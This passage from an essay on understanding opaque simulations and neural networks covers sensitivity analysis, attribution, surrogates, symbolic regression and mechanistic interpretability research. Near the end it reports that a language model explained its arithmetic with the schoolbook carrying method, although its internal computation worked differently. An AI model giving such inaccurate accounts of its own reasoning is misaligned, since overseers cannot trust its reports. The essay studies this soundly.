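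Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, that whether Sullivan is right depends on what understanding means. They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding, but in that sense the claim is not very informative. They argue that if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, people's poor understanding of neural networks does limit what they can understand by using them. Boge also thinks Sullivan's account does not go far enough.

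The reply seems right, partly because opacity makes the link harder to establish. Schelling's rule includes its supposed cause, the share of like neighbours that people want, so social scientists knew what to ask in a survey. Deep Patient's connection strengths do not show researchers what to look for in a clinical trial, so they first have to find out which patterns in the records it uses. Sullivan concedes part of this by requiring modellers to know roughly which features a network relies on and accepting that a complete black box would explain nothing. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan (2022) adds that people need more transparency about a model's inferences when mistakes would do more harm.

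Sullivan's argument is still a useful corrective for simulations. Making Artificial Anasazi's code easier to read, for example, would not provide the missing evidence that real farmers followed its rules.

### Simulated plasma and images of black holes

Astronomers work with both simulations and neural networks when they make images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world so that they work almost like a single dish the size of the Earth. Because there are few dishes, the data have large gaps, and many different images would fit them. An algorithm has to choose among these images using further assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. The work is slow, and astronomers hope that machine learning will speed it up. An image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that appeared in 2024 used observations from 2018.

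In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that the physical simulations pose a more serious problem than the neural networks. The simulations use established equations to calculate how hot, magnetised gas moves in strong gravity. When the collaboration compared its simulations with observations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, every model failed at least one test, and many flickered more than the real source. Doboszewski and Elder call these models opaque in the sense that Winsberg uses for climate models, meaning that modellers don't fully understand why the models succeed in some respects and fail in others.

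This affects machine learning because astronomers may train networks on simulated images. If the simulated gas behaves wrongly, a network can learn the error. Interpreting the network would not help much, since even a perfect account of how it works might show only that it had copied the simulations faithfully.

Doboszewski and Elder therefore recommend that astronomers trust machine learning only where other methods provide an independent check, in which case they see little need to make the networks interpretable. That is reasonable for judging whether an image is reliable, provided the other methods are independent. Two networks trained on the same simulations would not be independent of each other. But even a reliable image of Sagittarius A* would not explain why astronomers' simulated gas flickers too much.

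### Simulated people run by language models

In some recent agent-based models, a language model decides what each agent does. In a 2023 example, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a small simulated town. The program gave the language model a description of each agent and a record of what that agent had seen and done, and the model generated the agent's next action. One agent started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party, and news of it spread through the town.

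In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed the growing number of simulations that use language models as agents. They found that many researchers judged their results only by whether the behaviour seemed believable, and that even the most careful tests were inadequate. They also argued that language models were likely to worsen some old problems of agent-based modelling, because causes are hard to disentangle when the agents are themselves black boxes.

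These simulations combine two obstacles that the hand-written network and the collision-sorting network have separately. The agents affect one another over many steps, and nobody can read the rule that any of them follows. An agent's description may give its age, job and political views, but how the description leads to an action is hidden. In Schelling's model, a modeller can lower the required share of like neighbours from a third to a fifth without changing anything else, but telling a language model that a character is "slightly more tolerant" may change the character in other ways as well.

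Language models have also learned from a lot of writing about people, including accounts of segregation and online quarrels. If the simulated residents of a town separate into two groups, the separation may have emerged from their interactions, or the language model may have reproduced a pattern from that writing. Schelling's model can't have this problem, because its rule depends only on the neighbouring squares.

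Later in 2025, Larooij and Törnberg built such a simulation themselves for *Can We Fix Social Media?* Their agents could post, share and follow one another on a very simple platform. Like-minded agents clustered together, a few accounts received most of the attention, and agents with more extreme views had an advantage, although the platform had no elaborate algorithm for choosing what agents saw. The six remedies the researchers tested brought only modest improvements, and some made other problems worse.

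This may explain how such problems could arise without a sophisticated recommendation algorithm, but it doesn't show whether they come from sharing and following or from how the language model represents people's behavior online. Researchers could test this by running the same platform with agents that follow a few written rules. If the clusters and dominant accounts still appeared, the language model would not be needed to explain them.

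## Methods for interpreting simulations and neural networks

Researchers study both simulations and neural networks by changing one part of a model and seeing how the result changes. For example, they replace language-model agents with agents that follow written rules. They also vary the inputs, fit simpler models to the output and search for equations. All of these methods produce numbers or pictures that people can mistake for an explanation. A stricter test is whether people can use the description to answer what-if questions and predict what the model will do in cases they haven't tried.

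### Sensitivity analysis and feature attribution

Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input. The CovidSim study used it to pick out the three parameters that mattered most. A common measure is the Sobol' index:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output and X is one of the inputs. E[Y | X] is the average output for a given value of X while the other inputs vary, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

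In the person-by-person epidemic, if people mix well, the reproduction number R₀ is proportional to r³p, where r is the infection radius and p the infection probability. If r and p are each independently uncertain by 5 per cent, the radius makes R₀ uncertain by about 15 per cent and the probability makes it uncertain by 5 per cent. Variance is the square of this uncertainty, so the radius contributes nine times as much variance, and the Sobol' indices are about 0.9 and 0.1. Without the formula, a modeller could estimate the same indices from many runs, but couldn't tell from them alone that R₀ depends on the cube of the radius. The indices also depend on the chosen ranges. If the probability were uncertain by 15 per cent instead, the two inputs would matter equally.

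Feature attribution divides up a single result among the inputs, which machine-learning researchers call features. A popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a campaign against seasonal influenza cuts the infection radius by a tenth and the infection probability by a fifth, so that R₀ falls from 1.3 to 0.76. How much of the fall is due to each change depends on which one we make first:

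| Order of the changes | Fall due to radius | Fall due to probability |
|---|---|---|
| Radius first | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Probability first | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The averages add up to the whole fall of 0.54 in R₀, which is the method's main attraction, but they don't show how further changes would affect R₀. Cutting the radius by another tenth of its original value would lower R₀ by only 0.23 more, and nobody could work that out from the attribution of 0.32.

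### Switching off a rule or a unit

Researchers can also remove part of a model and run it again. Machine-learning researchers call this ablation. Simulation modellers do the same by removing rules. For example, Axelrod compared the norms model with and without the metanorm, and Janssen estimated the population of Long House Valley without any household rules.

The three-unit network for rule 110 shows how similar the method is for rules and networks. Its output is h₁ − h₂ − h₃, and h₃ is 1 only when all three cells are black. Fixing h₃ at zero makes three black cells give black instead of white and changes nothing else. The result is rule 238, under which a cell turns black if it or its right neighbour is black. A single black cell then grows into a solid block of t + 1 cells after t steps. All of rule 110's complexity therefore depends on h₃, or equivalently on one entry in the rule's table.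 But saying that h₃ produces the complexity would be misleading, because h₃ only detects three black cells.

Fixing h₂ at zero causes a different problem. A white cell followed by two black ones then gives an output of 2, which doesn't represent a colour. In a stack of such networks, the next layer would receive a number it never receives in normal use, so the behaviour of later layers would reveal little about how the intact network works.

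Removing parts one at a time can also hide their combined effect. Suppose a disease spreads through both air and water, and each route alone would give an R₀ of 2. With both open, R₀ is 4 and about 98 per cent of people catch the disease. Closing either one lowers this to 80 per cent, so each route seems to account for only 18 percentage points, although closing both would prevent the outbreak.

### Sixteen imitations of Schelling's model

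Sensitivity analysis and attribution need many runs, so researchers often apply them to a surrogate model, a faster model that is fitted to the inputs and outputs of the original and doesn't have to be readable. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that the word has a different use in explainable machine learning, where a surrogate is a simplified model that people can read, such as a short decision tree fitted to a network's outputs.

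Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, tried the approach on Schelling's model of segregation. Their version has five inputs:

- the number of groups, from 2 to 5
- the share of squares that are occupied, from 1 to 100 per cent
- the length of the grid's side, from 10 to 40 squares
- how far each resident looks, from 1 to 10 squares
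- the threshold, between 0 and 1, that decides whether a resident is content with the mix of neighbours

One output is whether everybody settles within 1,000 steps. The other, called sparsity, is meant to measure how dispersed the groups are. To calculate it, the program adds up the unlike neighbours and empty squares around each resident, divides by the number of like neighbours (including the resident, to avoid dividing by zero), and averages the results across all residents.

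Saves and colleagues chose 200 combinations of inputs and ran each five times, which took about a day and a half. The residents settled in 546 of the 1,000 runs. The team then trained 16 surrogates on 50 of the combinations and tested them on the other 150. These are some of the results:

| Surrogate | Error in sparsity | Score for predicting whether residents settle |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (a pretrained neural network) | 4.31 | 0.86 |
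| Quadratic formula | 6.35 | 0.77 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 6.86 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian process (a flexible smooth fit) | 8.22 | 0.87 |
| Linear formula | 8.56 | 0.82 |
| Nearest neighbours (an average of similar cases) | 11.75 | 0.30 |

Errors are root mean square, and a score of 1 is perfect while 0 is no better than chance. The average sparsity across all runs was about 7.6, so even the best surrogate was typically off by more than half the average. The surrogates were much better at predicting whether the residents would settle.

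According to the explanation tools, the threshold mattered most for whether residents settled, and the share of occupied squares mattered most for sparsity. Grid size had little effect on either. Predictions about settling were least certain near a tipping point in the threshold, whose position depended on how crowded the grid was. This would be hard to discover by following individual moves.

The finding about sparsity is less informative because it follows partly from the definition. If the program counts the eight surrounding squares, a resident with no neighbors has a ratio of 8/1 whether or not anyone has moved. A nearly empty grid must therefore have high sparsity, which a reader can see from the formula without a surrogate.

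Different surrogates also gave different explanations. The nearest-neighbours model made most inputs look important, while the random forest made one stand out for each output. When Saves and colleagues compared how all 16 ranked the inputs, the surrogates fell into two groups. The researchers concluded that in most cases the explanations described the surrogate rather than Schelling's model. Surrogates with similar predictions tended to have similar explanations, and the researchers recommend relying on explanations that several accurate surrogates share. This is sensible, though all 16 learned from the same 50 combinations and could share a mistake. Checking an explanation against the simulation could take thousands of runs for each result, or several days at the speed of this study.

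Palar and colleagues object in their survey that surrogates inherit the opacity of the simulations they imitate and often make it worse, because they add assumptions and errors of their own. They still recommend combining surrogates with explanation tools, since only a model that takes little compute can be run enough times for the tools to work. How much opacity a surrogate adds depends on its type. TabPFN, which nobody can read, had the lowest error in sparsity, and the quadratic formula had the second lowest. With five inputs, the formula has only 21 coefficients, few enough for a patient person to read.

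### Fitting an equation to a simulation

An equation that reproduces a simulation's output would be a surrogate that people can also reason with. Nardini, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Learning differential equation models from stochastic agent-based model simulations*, explain how to find one. Their main example is a grid of simulated biological cells. Each tries to divide at a rate P_p and puts the new cell on a neighbouring site chosen at random, but fails if that site is occupied. Cells also die at a rate P_d, and move to neighbouring sites at a rate of 1. If the occupied sites were scattered independently, the share C of sites that are occupied would follow the equation

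dC/dt = P_pC(1 − C) − P_dC

To find an equation without this assumption, Nardini and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times and averaged C at each of 100 moments. They estimated the rate of change of C from the differences between values at nearby moments. Then they listed terms that might appear in the equation (C, C², C³ and C⁴) and used regression to find their coefficients, with a penalty that removes terms that contribute little.

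With P_p at 0.01 and P_d at 0.005, the derived equation is dC/dt = 0.005C − 0.01C², and the method found 0.0047C − 0.0095C². When both rates are 50 times higher, the new cells have little time to move away from the old ones, so they form clusters and block each other. The derived equation predicts that half the sites will eventually be occupied. The fitted one is

dC/dt = 0.157C − 0.500C² + 0.331C³

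which levels off at about 44 per cent. Its mean squared error was a twentieth of the derived equation's.

The fitted equation describes the growth well, but its cubic term has no obvious meaning. Nardini and colleagues obtained a more readable equation by measuring the clustering directly. They defined F as the chance that two neighbouring sites are both occupied, divided by what that chance would be if the sites were independent, and replaced 1 − C in the derived equation with 1 − FC. The regression then gave a division rate of 0.503 and a death rate of 0.252, almost exactly the 0.5 and 0.25 in the rules. With clustering included in the equation, each coefficient corresponded to something a simulated cell does. But F changes over time, so predicting C from this equation requires either further equations for F or a simulation run in which to measure it.

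They also fitted equations to an SIR epidemic on a grid. Without clustering, R₀ would have been 5 in every version they tried. As infection and recovery became faster relative to movement, infected people formed clusters, and the R₀ from the fitted equations fell from 4.68 to 3.41. The standard SIR equations assume even mixing, and these values measure the effect of departing from that assumption.

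Fitted equations can also fail in new cases. An equation that Nardini and colleagues fitted to the first quarter of a growth curve predicted the rest well, but one fitted to only the first tenth predicted growth without limit. Each equation also applies to only one set of rates. To predict what would happen at a different division rate, researchers have to fit a new equation or find out how the coefficients change with the rate.

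### Looking for Newton's law in a network

Symbolic regression automatically searches for a short formula that fits data, without needing a fixed list of terms. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used it in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* to extract a law from a neural network. They trained the network on 30 years of positions and velocities for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies in total). The network computed an interaction for every pair of bodies. For each body, the program added up the interactions and divided the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration.

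After training, a search program tested more than 100 million combinations of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division against the network's interactions. The formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation:

F = GM₁M₂/r²

Replacing the trained interaction with this formula reduced the average error in the bodies' masses from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

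The search succeeded partly because Lemos and colleagues had built physics into the network. They divided the total interaction on each body by one number, which makes that number the body's mass by Newton's second law. They also required the interactions between two bodies to be equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. These constraints fixed where the force appeared in the network, so the search only had to find its form. Lemos and colleagues say the result would have been impossible without such assumptions.

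In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, on simulated orbits from millions of solar systems. The network had 109 million connection strengths, and its only task was to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² measures fit and 1 is perfect.

They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, and applied symbolic regression to its answers. With five different samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Two were

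F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Both formulas have inconsistent units as written. The second, for example, adds a distance to the reciprocal of a mass. Three of the five formulas don't include the distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave another model the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Symbolic regression always returns its best formula, even when no simple one exists, so a formula containing cosines of masses doesn't show that the network calculates them. A small planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the positions contain little information about it, which made the test harder. Lemos and colleagues had the same difficulty with bodies that barely affect others. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the positions do reveal the distance. It is safer to conclude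 that people could use this network to predict orbits but not to answer questions about forces.

### What the follow-up found

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the network started training with no information about which intervals were adjacent. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space. Their own experiments used continuous coordinates and a simplified set of orbits. They also added noise to the positions during training, which made the network less likely to accumulate errors.

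These changes improved the predictions, but the force still did not appear clearly inside the network until Liu and colleagues limited how much of the past it received. To look for it they used probes. A probe is a simple formula, fitted by regression, that tries to read a quantity off the values of a network's internal units. These are approximate R² values for the probes:

| Past positions available to the network | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
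|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can predict an orbit roughly as Johannes Kepler did, by finding the ellipse and continuing along it. With only two it needs something like Newton's method, as a short calculation shows. If a is the acceleration and Δt the time between positions, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

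For a circular orbit of radius 1 in units where GM is 1, the acceleration is 1 towards the centre. With a time step of 0.2, a current position of (1, 0) and a previous position of (0.9801, −0.1987), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next position. The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Without the acceleration, the first coordinate would be 1.0199. A network given only two positions therefore also needs the acceleration, which the force law supplies.

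The network with the longer memory represented force less clearly but made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian type of network would cope with situations very unlike its training data. This is plausible, since Kepler's ellipses don't apply if a third large body is present, but their experiments didn't test it.

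A probe shows that people can read a quantity off a network's units, but not that the network uses it, a weakness Vafa and colleagues raise about probes in general. Liu and colleagues could test their interpretation by altering the part of the network that encodes the force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes as Newton's law requires. They also had to know that force was worth looking for, and they chose two positions because Newton's law needs two. Lemos and colleagues built in much more physics, but someone studying an unknown system might not know even as much as Liu and colleagues did.

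### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the procedure a small neural network had learned and tested their finding by removing parts of the network. They had trained the network, a one-layer transformer, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 50 give 37.

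The network turned out to work with angles. It represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Then it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the angle for the sum. To score each possible answer c, the network uses a third identity:

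cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores together. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

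Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this sum slightly improved the results. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but when they removed all the others, its performance improved slightly. The description can therefore be used to predict the effects of changing parts of the network. It also applies to pairs the network had not seen, since the network trained on only 30 per cent of the possible pairs and the procedure is the same for the rest.

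Knowing the procedure also helped Nanda and colleagues explain why the network improved abruptly on pairs it had not trained on. It soon gave correct answers for its training pairs, but it got most others wrong until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times. By measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies, they showed that the circular procedure had developed gradually before the abrupt improvement, which came when training removed the memorised answers.

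*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found some transformers solving the same problem with this "Clock" procedure and others with one called "Pizza", which is unfamiliar but still interpretable. A perfect score therefore doesn't show which procedure a network follows. Researchers have not yet explained the training that produces these procedures as fully as the procedures themselves, which the paper describes as an open problem.

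Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because the network was small, the task was exactly defined, and mathematicians already knew how to analyse it with sines and cosines.

### Partial explanations of language models

Large language models perform many tasks, most of which have no exact definition. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which combined surrogates, attribution and interventions to study the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a surrogate for parts of the network, with units that respond to more recognisable things than the original units do, such as mentions of Texas. They then traced which of these units contributed to a particular answer, and checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original network.

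When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the units for Texas became active and the model output "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". They had correctly predicted this change, which is much stronger evidence of how the model works than a list of important words in the question.

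The team also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of units computed the approximate sum and another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's own account of its reasoning is therefore not a reliable substitute for examining the network.

The Anthropic researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. In the accompanying paper on methods, the replacement model they used as a surrogate for the original chose the same next word about half the time.

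Also in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a related method for finding recognisable units. Simple probes detected harmful requests better than the autoencoders did. In December the team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to more limited problems on which it could measure progress.

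A partial explanation can still be useful if people know where it applies. The explanation in the Dallas example would be more useful if the same units also accounted for questions about other cities and for different wordings, because researchers could then predict the model's answers to questions they hadn't yet analysed. With the modular-addition network, they can make such predictions for all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nobody can list every question people might ask a language model, so researchers have to test each explanation on new questions to find out where it applies.
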